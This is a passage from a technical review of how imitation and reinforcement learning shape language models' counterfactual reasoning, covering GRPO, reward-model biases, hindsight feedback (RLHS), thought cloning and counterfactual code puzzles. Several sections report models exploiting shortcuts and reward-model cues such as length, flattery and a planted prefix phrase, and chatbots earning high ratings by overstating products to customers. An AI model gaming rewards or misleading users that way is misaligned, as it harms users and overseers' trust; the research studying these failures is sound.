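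Varied problems therefore matter because they make it harder to raise the score without a better method. But they have to vary in ways that make the shortcut fail. If the training puzzles were so alike that the shortcut worked 80% of the time, the share of abducing traces would rise only to 12.5%, even in the favourable case where the model can choose only between methods. Real training falls between these extremes, because an update that makes one response more likely also affects similar responses to other prompts.

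### Comparing answers during training

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and the training program scores them. The program then gives each response an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight responses are right, each right one gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

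Comparing the scores of a group of responses to the same puzzle resembles counterfactual reasoning, since it shows what the score would have been if the model had answered differently. But the training program makes the comparison, which affects the model only by changing its weights. When a user later asks the model a question, it writes one response and has no others to compare it with. The comparison also varies the response rather than the puzzle's input. The program can find out how another response would have scored by generating one and checking it, without inferring a hidden fact.

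GRPO can still favour sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. With the numbers above, traces that abduce would start with an average advantage of about +1.21 and shortcuts with about −0.06.

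The theorem gives the direction in which the reward shifts the model's reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning will become dominant. Wen and colleagues expect unsound reasoning to produce fewer right answers as training goes on. But if the model can learn which answers happen to be right, unsound shortcuts become right almost every time on the training prompts. Once every response in a group earns the same score, the model has no differences to learn from, so abduction stops becoming more common even if it is still rare.

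### Can training without planning produce a planner?

*Model-based* algorithms predict where each action would lead and compare the results, while *model-free* ones make rewarded actions more likely without modelling how the world would respond. GRPO is model-free, which might suggest that it can produce only habits, not the imagined alternatives that counterfactual reasoning needs.

Some researchers reject this conclusion because the language model has already copied people who plan. They argue that pretraining on enormous amounts of human text makes the model model-based before it receives any reward, so lessons about model-free learners that start from nothing don't apply. Others argue more cautiously that a system with no explicit model of the world can still pursue goals flexibly if it has seen behaviour that achieves them, its input includes the current goal, and it generalises well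 enough. They add that the term "model-based" is unclear outside traditional reinforcement learning, so it may be better to ask which properties of a system lead to which behaviour.

The dispute is partly about whether a smart enough model-based system will aim at reward itself. Those who doubt this often argue that people can plan, yet many would refuse to leave their families for a machine that gave them pleasant experiences for life. The answer matters less for counterfactual skill, because someone can be good at imagining alternatives regardless of her goals.

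The argument from copying seems right that a model could learn the skill of counterfactual reasoning. A trace that tries one value of r after another is a small simulation written in words. A model-free algorithm can make such traces more common without representing what they are about, because it strengthens text that tends to come before a right answer. But it would equally strengthen text that only looks like a simulation, as long as a right answer followed.

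According to one proposal, the human brain's internal reward can respond directly to what a person is imagining or planning. A driver who imagines what would have happened if she had looked at her phone feels dread, and that feeling could train how she thinks about driving even though nothing happened. In current machine learning, by contrast, the reward usually depends on states and actions, and the closest equivalents to a reward on thoughts are crude penalties on a network's internal activity.

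Model-free algorithms can make limited use of imagined outcomes. In some work on Atari games, a network first learns to predict the game and its rewards, and a model-free algorithm then practises inside the predicted game. The imagined outcomes earn rewards, but the algorithm treats them as ordinary play, and someone had to build the simulation first.

### When the score follows length and style

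The worked example used a perfect check. A reward model learns from people's choices instead, normally on the assumption that the chance of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Small biases in these choices can have large effects. Suppose raters can't judge which answer is right, but prefer smooth, confident prose 55% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, which the formula for the optimum turns into a factor of $e^{2}$, or 7.4, when β = 0.1. If shortcut traces are the smoother ones, the share of abducing traces falls from 5% to 0.7%.

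*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models wrongly treat length and formatting as signs of quality because these correlate with preferred answers in the training data. Wang and colleagues add flattery to these cues and point out that more data of the same kind won't help, since it would contain the same misleading association.

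In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a planted cue reduces a reward model's accuracy. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, a standard reward model trained on this data picked the preferred answer 59.2% of the time, 11.4 points lower than one trained on the clean data. Their own design, which separates features that should affect the reward from features that shouldn't, lost 1.7 points.

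They also tested how training with different reward models affects the language model. In maths training, a standard reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 80.4% to 85.5%, but lowered it on the harder MATH set from 53.3% to 50.1%. With another existing design, the predicted rewards drifted far from the true scores, and average accuracy on the two sets fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.

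In the maths tests, the existing reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. This is the opposite of the bias people usually worry about, and it would be bad for abduction, since testing seven values of r takes more words than guessing. The evidence is only suggestive, because the longer solutions Yang and colleagues compared may have belonged to harder problems.

Some fixes for reward models use counterfactuals. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer so that one real quality changes, such as its factual accuracy, and label the better version as preferred. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences that don't matter. The method improved the reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test by up to 5.4%. The language model being trained isn't shown these comparisons,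 so they give it no practice at counterfactual questions.

### Showing raters how things turned out

Ordinary human feedback has another weakness when the value of a response depends on what happens later. A rater who scores shopping advice right after the conversation has to predict whether the purchase will work out, and the advice influences her prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by making her too optimistic.

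Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see the table of prices and features, so the customer has to ask about them. If she needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot wrongly claims that a model has it, she may be happy with the advice until the television arrives. In the hindsight version, the evaluator rates the chatbot after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The simulated outcome is based on the facts about the product, not the chatbot's claims, so exaggeration doesn't improve it.

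Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during training. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, then ran a test in which 200 people used a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

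| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first, people liked the chatbot trained on immediate feedback as much as the one trained on hindsight. But those who used the immediate-feedback chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The improvement from hindsight training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

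Hindsight makes the reward depend on consequences, but only those of the choice the customer made. She doesn't learn how she would have fared with another television. For shopping, the simulator could presumably work that out from the product table. After a real accident, waiting reveals more about what happened, which may help with abduction, but it can't reveal what would have happened otherwise. The experiment also measured honest advice, not counterfactual reasoning, and used a language model in place of human raters during training, so its evidence about counterfactual reasoning is at best indirect.

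### Habits that reward amplifies

If reward mostly reweights the habits a model copied, two models that copied different habits should respond differently to the same reward. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

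Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Llama then improved under reward at least as much as Qwen. Traces that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Traces filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. So the benefit came from the habits, not from correct solutions or extra length.

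In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues searched mathematical web pages for the same habits and found them infrequent. They selected pages with the habits, had a model rewrite these into a question, a thought process and an answer, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen, while a control version trained on pages without the habits improved little. This experiment is closer to copying people because the reasoning patterns came from web documents, presumably written mostly by people, although a model had rewritten the words.

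After Llama had learned all four habits by copying, training with reward strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Working backwards from a target is the habit most like abduction, and Llama evidently didn't need it much to solve Countdown problems when it had the other habits. A model could lose a copied habit of inferring hidden facts in the same way, if it can solve the rewarded problems without it.

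### Does reward add new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reward only amplifies abilities a model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail on the first try, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. Pass@k at high k therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it does so.

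One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, training raised first-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them.

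The formula for the optimum explains why training would favour solutions the base model already had, but not why coverage would shrink, because at the optimum right answers to every training problem become more likely. The shrinkage must come from how real training works, since it uses few samples per problem and changes made for one problem affect others. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the reference model in most of their own runs. Adding a small penalty didn't help, and pass@128 was much lower.

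A Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that copying can teach a model new reasoning patterns, which current RLVR can't do.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base at every k up to 1,024. Their objection is reasonable for maths, where answers are often single numbers, but weaker for programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover. Yue and colleagues had also read the traces for the hardest grade-school problems the base model solved, and found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, with some manual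 checks, so their result depends on how well that model detects errors.

Later studies support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries, although longer training did bring a modest real gain in reasoning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised pass@256 slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still favour amplification, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning errors hardly changed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and grew steadily. These suggest that training created new internal mechanisms,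 but a new feature needn't mean that the model can solve a new kind of problem.

The most promising evidence that reward can create new reasoning comes from models combining skills they already have. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown with reward alone. The models could then solve larger problems, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from training, though some structures stayed difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4% of three-problem chains right, compared with 40.3% after training on the original single problems.

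Practising the parts separately seems to be much less useful. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared reward on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with reward on tasks that combined several operations. Training on single operations alone didn't teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on individual maths skills, including a rise of nearly 70 percentage points from 13% on one geometry task, but only limited success at combining skills learned separately. In one setting, training with reward undid a base model's good performance on unfamiliar problems.

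A counterfactual answer combines skills too, one for each of its three steps. If a model has already copied each step, rewarding it on whole problems may well teach it to combine them, but rewarding it on separate steps probably won't. There is much less reason to expect whole-problem rewards to work if the copied text never shows anyone inferring a hidden fact. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives reasonable probability to the desired responses.

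## Experiments with agents trained on recorded thoughts

Copying alone, without any reward, can teach an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to discover causal links that never appeared in its training data. The best evidence comes from a 2023 study in which agents copied an experimenter. In a second study that year, agents copied an expert's thoughts as well as its actions. Both studies used a hand-written program as the expert instead of a person, and neither tested whether the agents could work out what would have happened in a past case. Researchers have since begun to train agents on what people say while they act.

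### Copying an experimenter

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to discover causes by experiment just from reading about other people's experiments. They argue that it could, if it learns two things. The first is a routine that reveals how any system of a certain kind works, such as changing each variable in turn and watching the others. This is easy to copy because it is always the same. The second is how to use the results. The agent can in principle learn this from recordings too, because once it has run the routine, its own observations contain everything it needs. The recordings don't have to include the causal facts about a new system, because the agent discovers those by experimenting.

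This plan also avoids self-delusion, in which an imitator mistakes its own actions for evidence of what an expert knew. It avoids this because the expert starts out knowing no more than the imitator.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea on systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode used a new, random set of causal links with random strengths and noise. The agent first had five steps for experiments, and at each one it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose the best variable to set. The agent learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of a program that set each variable once and then took the best action.

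In the recordings, D never affected E, either directly or through other variables, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E. The network's design didn't treat the variables as interchangeable, so the agent couldn't automatically apply what it had learned about A and B to D and E. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, even when the right action was to set D itself.

A high reward doesn't prove that the agent worked out the causal structure, because cruder rules can also do quite well. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four such rules:

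- The *value* rule repeats the experiment that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- The *change* rule picks the experiment that moved the goal variable the most, and reverses it if the variable fell.
- Two *correlation* rules fit regression lines to the observed values, either one variable at a time or all together, and pick the variable with the steepest slope.

The first two rules can go wrong in a simple case. Suppose the goal is to raise C, which starts at zero. Each unit of A adds 1 to C and each unit of B adds 1.5, and the system shrinks negative results to a fifth of their size. Ignoring noise, setting A to 4 gives C = 4. Setting B to −4 gives −6, which shrinks to −1.2. An agent following either rule therefore chooses A. But setting B to 4 would give C = 6, and an agent that allows for the shrinking can work this out from the same two experiments.

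The agent's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more closely than they matched any of the four rules, on both familiar and new systems. An agent trained only on linear systems still earned over 75% of the optimal reward on nonlinear ones.

The agent needed varied recordings to do this. The main experiment used 1,277 arrangements of causal links. With 428, the agent did worse on new arrangements, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorising its training data.

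Setting every variable in turn becomes impractical in larger systems, so Lampinen and colleagues also tested a system of ten variables, only five of which mattered in any one episode. A cue marked the relevant five, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen anyone experiment on, and then used the results to reach its goal.

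### What explanations add

In a harder set of tasks, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these dimensions was secretly "correct", and the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that dimension. It could use a magic wand to make an object unique in, say, shape, then pick it up to see whether shape was correct. After three such trials, it lost the wand and had to choose between objects that were each unique in a different dimension.

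During training, the agent also learned to predict short explanations of what had happened, for example that shape was the correct dimension and this object was the only square. Agents that copied the same expert but didn't predict explanations learned the task much less well.

Explanations could also affect what agents learned when the recorded actions were ambiguous. In another version of the task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the recordings couldn't show which of these mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to predict explanations about shape and others to predict ones about colour or texture. In a later test, different objects were unique in colour, shape and texture, and each group chose according to the feature its explanations had described.

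This supports the view that text can supply causal information that observations alone lack. However, the agents followed whichever explanation they received, so a model that copies people's explanations could just as easily learn their mistakes.

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, without fine-tuning or human feedback. Lampinen and colleagues turned the object game into words and put four example games in the prompt. The correct dimension was always one of two in the examples, such as colour or shape, and the third in the test. To find a good prompt, they tried ten sets of examples on 20 games that used the two dimensions from the examples, and kept the best set.

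Chinchilla could solve games with the new dimension only if the four examples it was given included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. When the final choice included an unexpected fourth object, it also did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. Four examples can't teach a model much from scratch, so most of this ability presumably came from the text it had copied in pretraining. This makes the result the part of the study most relevant to what models can learn by copying human writing.

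Chinchilla's performance depended on how the expert in the examples behaved. The expert normally tested colour, shape and texture in that order, even after finding the correct one. When the expert instead stopped at the correct one, Chinchilla did far worse on games where texture was the new dimension. The examples no longer showed the expert testing texture or failing more than once. People usually stop looking once they find an answer, so records of their reasoning probably have similar gaps.

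Lampinen and colleagues' results are good evidence against the claim that a system trained by copying can only recite causal facts.

### A new experiment can't replay a past case

The agents in the five-variable task succeeded only because they could run experiments during the test. Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that could only watch the system, and these did much worse, even on familiar arrangements of links. A language model that answers a question about a past accident has the same limitation, unless the written evidence happens to include the right experiments.

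Experiments also answer interventional questions, not counterfactual ones. Setting D to 4 shows what happens to E under new random noise, but what E would have been in a past case depends on the noise in that case. The expert never worked out the noise in a past case, so the agent had no example of this step to copy.

The object game comes closer to counterfactual reasoning. The agent has to infer which dimension is correct from what happened, then keep that fact fixed while considering a different choice. Once it knows that shape is correct, it has enough information to tell whether picking another object earlier would have earned a reward. But the task includes no questions about earlier choices. The agent also chooses its own evidence, whereas someone explaining an accident has to use whatever evidence is left.

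The experts were close to perfect. The training data was practically unlimited, since no agent in the two training tasks saw the same episode twice. The causal systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that copying is as good as practice, and they expect models that also receive active training, such as RLHF, to develop more robust causal strategies.

### Copying thoughts along with actions

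The agents in the object game learned to predict explanations of results, but they didn't copy the thoughts behind the expert's actions. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents to copy such thoughts from recordings of people thinking out loud while they act, such as YouTube videos in which players talk through a game.

Their agent has two parts. One writes a thought, based on the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts. The other chooses an action, based on the mission, what the agent has seen and the current thought. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

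$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha\,\log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1})\;-\;\log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)\Big]$$

Here m is the mission, and $o_t$, $th_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation, thought and action at step t. The first term falls as the agent gives more probability to the recorded thought, and the second falls as it gives more probability to the recorded action. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so the thought term has twice the weight of the action term.

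The paper's experiment used recordings of a program that solves mazes in BabyAI, a simple simulated world. It used no human thoughts, although the paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking. Hu and Clune wrote rules that turned the program's internal state into phrases such as "open red door to explore". They produced one million recordings this way and added some random thoughts and actions to make them less tidy.

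The experiments used BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI environment. It has nine rooms, some behind locked doors, and the agent sees only a small patch of squares in front of it. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and then pick up the green key. The main comparison was between Thought Cloning and behavioural cloning on the actions alone. Another control used the Thought Cloning network without training it on the recorded thoughts.

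| Training method | Recordings | Success on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning network, no recorded thoughts | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 1 million | 96.2% |

The control's 65.5% result probably overstates the value of the recorded thoughts. The control did much worse than plain behavioural cloning, so its network may have been hard to train without them. The larger behavioural-cloning network is a fairer comparison. Its failure rate was 7.3%, about twice Thought Cloning's 3.8%.

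Hu and Clune also tested the agents on mazes that took more steps to solve or had more complex missions than those in training. Training mazes took 84 steps on average, and the hardest test mazes took more than 425. The further the mazes were from the training data in either respect, the more Thought Cloning outperformed behavioural cloning. When the solver supplied the thoughts, the agent did almost perfectly even on the hardest mazes, so its failures came mainly from the thoughts it generated itself. However, the test missions still combined the same four basic tasks as those in training.

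An early version of the agent had trouble recovering from its own mistakes, as theory predicts for imitators. During training it had always received the solver's correct thoughts as input, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. In one test it decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until the run ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

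The agent's thoughts influenced its actions. When Hu and Clune declared certain actions unsafe and stopped the agent whenever it generated a thought about taking one, they prevented almost all of those actions. But the design makes such influence likely, since the agent uses its current thought as an input when choosing each action.

The experiment shows that an agent can benefit from copying thoughts that are relevant, almost always correct and matched to the right action, but people's commentary is much messier. The solver's thoughts were also only plans for what to do next, so the agent had no examples of asking how things might have gone differently.

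### Experts who leave only actions

Most recordings of skilled behaviour contain no thoughts at all. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, have a language model invent possible reasons for an expert's action, then keep the ones that help it predict that action. The model they trained was Qwen3-8B. For each situation it receives a rough description of what the expert does and writes eight explanations. Each explanation z gets the score

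$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

where x is the situation and y the expert's action. If the model would normally give the expert's action a probability of 20%, and the explanation raises this to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The model then trains on the best two explanations with positive scores, together with the expert's action, and the process repeats.

The experts were programs that solve poker variants and other games with hidden information. For a cube-stacking task, the demonstrations came from stronger language models, and a simpler score measured whether the explanation led to the expert's action. The student also started with reasoning traces written by a stronger model, so the only human reasoning involved was what these models had already absorbed.

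In one test, the LeAct student learned a small poker game with half of the card ranks and then played with the other half. Its strategy differed from the solver's by 0.72, where 0 is a perfect match. A student that copied only actions scored 2.11, and one that learned from its own best attempts scored 2.07. Yang and colleagues say that the LeAct student avoids the worst failures but doesn't transfer cleanly. On cube-stacking tasks that none of the stronger models had fully solved, the LeAct student placed 58% of the cubes correctly, compared with 48% before this training and 40% after copying actions alone.

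The method finds reasons that are useful to the student, which may not be the expert's reasons. This could be a serious problem with human experts who know something the student doesn't. The explanation "the prize is in box 1" would get a high score for the expert who was told which box held the prize, even though the student couldn't have known it. The poker solvers avoid this problem because their strategies use only what the player can see.

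### Recording what people think

Several projects since 2025 start from human behaviour but get the thoughts behind it in different ways. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) records people using computers, then has Claude 3.7 Sonnet guess the thought behind each action and write it down. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper about a video game agent, had players describe their own actions after they finished playing.

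*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, comes much closer to what Hu and Clune proposed. It argues that reconstructing a player's thoughts afterwards is nearly impossible, so players spoke while they played, commenting on at least three key moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model removed noise and made the reasoning more logically consistent. The developers then moved each thought next to the later action it matched best.

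Even the recorded actions were difficult to copy. Small delays made them appear after their effects on the screen, which could have taught the agent to work out what the player had just done instead of deciding what to do next. The developers corrected the timing using the position of the mouse cursor. More than 90% of actions repeated the previous one, so an agent could predict most of them without understanding the game. The developers therefore halved an action's weight in training each time it repeated.

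The finished agent succeeded about twice as often as the previous best on open-ended Minecraft tasks. But it had also trained on more than 500 billion tokens of varied data and used a new way of representing actions, so this result doesn't show how much the spoken thoughts contributed.

Recorded thoughts may need some editing. *Dyna-Think* (2025) trained agents on DeepSeek-R1's traces and found that imagined events unrelated to the final action made the agents worse. It then used GPT-4o to cut each trace down to the reasoning, the action and a simulation of what that action would do. This might help an agent plan, but it could harm counterfactual skill. A thought about how the last move could have gone differently may look irrelevant to the next move, so an editor might remove the reasoning that a model needs to copy.

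Less heavily edited recordings are also becoming available. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) automates the transcription and coding of spoken reasoning, which makes large collections more practical. Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded 64 people talking while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar games (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026). The recordings cover 144 successful runs and 136,876 actions. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Such recordings could teach a model how people revise a belief, which a polished solution would probably leave out.

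But in half of the runs, the players described a rule without giving all its conditions, timing or amounts. For example, they said that an enemy followed them but not how far behind. That was enough for the player, who could see the screen, but a model that learns from the words may need the missing details. Liu and colleagues use the recordings to compare people with language models. As training data, 144 runs would be very little compared with Thought Cloning's million.

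*MIMESIS* (2026) first trained Qwen3.5 models to predict what users would say to an assistant. It then fine-tuned them on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote each message and how they understood the assistant's replies. The models learned to produce these explanations before the message itself, and reinforcement learning followed. The stages come in the same order as in RLHF, but they teach the models to imitate a user in conversation, which seldom requires counterfactual reasoning.

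## Experiments that train language models on counterfactual problems

The agents that copied recorded thoughts never had to work out what would have happened in a past case. Vashishtha and colleagues trained small language models on this kind of problem, teaching some to copy a stronger model's reasoning and rewarding others for right answers. Copying helped mainly on familiar kinds of puzzle, while the effects of reward carried over better to unfamiliar ones. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the models copied another model instead of people, and the reward came from an answer key for counterfactual questions, which ordinary human feedback lacks.

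### How the puzzles require abduction

The puzzles are short programs like the earlier one with the hidden number r. For each test puzzle, Vashishtha and colleagues also made an interventional version that reveals r. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the difference in scores should show how much harder abduction makes the task.

To get many varied programs, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet draft templates with gaps, then checked the templates by hand. Some gaps take a single number or operator, and others take a whole block of code, such as the contents of a branch. Two programs from the same template can therefore differ in structure as well as numbers. The researchers used an automatic comparison to remove programs that were too similar.

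As in the earlier example with remainders, several values of r often fit the output of a training program. The main measure, *exact match*, gives credit only for an answer that lists every possible value and no others. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit.

All the training programs used simple if-else branches. The tests included new programs of this kind and three less familiar sets:

- longer programs with if-else branches nested more deeply
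- programs with three hidden numbers instead of one
- programs with while-loops, which repeat a block of code as long as a condition holds.

The last test used word problems like Ravi's catering order. The hidden quantity could be a flat fee, a fee per item or an unknown number of extra items at a known price. If changing the hidden quantity didn't affect the answer, Vashishtha and colleagues replaced the problem.

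Loops can make abduction much harder. One of the test programs keeps two totals, which start at zero. The number of rounds it runs equals its input, and the rounds are numbered from 0. In each round, the program adds r plus the round number to the first total, and twice the round number to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, the program subtracts 5 from the first. After the last round, it adds the two totals, divides the sum by 5 and rounds down.

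An input of 10 gave 36, and the question is what an input of 8 would have given. The solver can't find r from a simple equation, because r also affects how often the program subtracts 5, but it can try different values. The output would be 35 if r were 8, 36 if r were 9, and 37 if r were 10, so r was 9. After eight rounds with r = 9, the totals are 60 and 56. Their sum is 116, so the answer is 23.

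### Released models and the hidden number

Before training any models, Vashishtha and colleagues tested existing ones. They report that strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual versions than on the interventional ones. Most models without a long reasoning stage solved under 10% of the counterfactual while-loop puzzles, but could solve over 70% when given r. The table gives exact-match scores on the counterfactual versions, in percent.

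| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

According to the paper's text, reasoning models such as o4-mini solve fewer than half of the counterfactual code puzzles, but in its table this is true only for programs with three hidden numbers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

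The gap was smaller but still clear on word problems. GPT-4o got 93.1% right when the problem stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it didn't. Llama-3.3-70B got 95.1% and 82.2%.

Some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves. In a sample puzzle with three hidden numbers, an input of 16 gave 3,640, and the code reduces this to

$$(16 + r_1)(r_1 + r_2 r_3) = 3640.$$

The task is to find the output for an input of 18. If $r_1$ was 10, the answer is 3,920, and if it was 19, the answer is 3,848. Both are possible with hidden numbers no larger than 20. If one of the other hidden numbers was 89, $r_1$ could also have been 4, which makes the answer 4,004. Whether 4,004 counts as a possible answer depends on how large the hidden numbers can be, which the sample prompt doesn't specify. A model could reason correctly and still fail an exact-match test by assuming the wrong range. This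 might partly explain why o4-mini did worst on this set.

### Copying compared with reward

In the copying experiment, Vashishtha and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The teacher had up to eight attempts at each of 5,500 if-else puzzles and stopped once it got the answer right. About 89% of the traces in the resulting training set had exactly the right answer.

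They also trained the same three starting models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), using the GRPO algorithm. These models received no worked solutions. For each if-else puzzle they wrote 24 responses, and a response earned a reward only if its list of answers was exactly right. The exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Test programs | Before training | After SFT | After RLVR |
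|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While-loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

RLVR did better on every set. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it roughly matched the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on the two hardest sets and far outperformed it on the other two.

The abstract of the paper's first version exaggerates how badly copying did. It says that SFT lowered accuracy on out-of-distribution tasks, but the table shows gains on two of the three unfamiliar code sets. On the third, while-loops, the drop was about six of the 480 test programs. The smallest model improved on all three sets, slightly on while-loops and by a lot on the other two. In the ICLR abstract, Vashishtha and colleagues narrowed the claim to out-of-distribution tasks "such as counterfactual math problems".

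On the word problems, the two methods changed accuracy in different directions. Vashishtha and colleagues report that RLVR on programs improved accuracy at every model size, with larger improvements in larger models, and that SFT consistently failed to transfer. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 39.0% before training. The RLVR improvement is the study's most impressive result for reward, because the training contained no word problems.

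Copying looks somewhat worse on F1, which gives partial credit. On the longer if-else programs, SFT raised exact match by 13.5 points but F1 by only 6.5, so the model probably learned in part to give complete lists. On while-loops, the model's F1 fell from 7.3 to 2.5. The teacher got 63.1% of the while-loop puzzles exactly right, so it had a more general skill than the student learned from the teacher's if-else traces.

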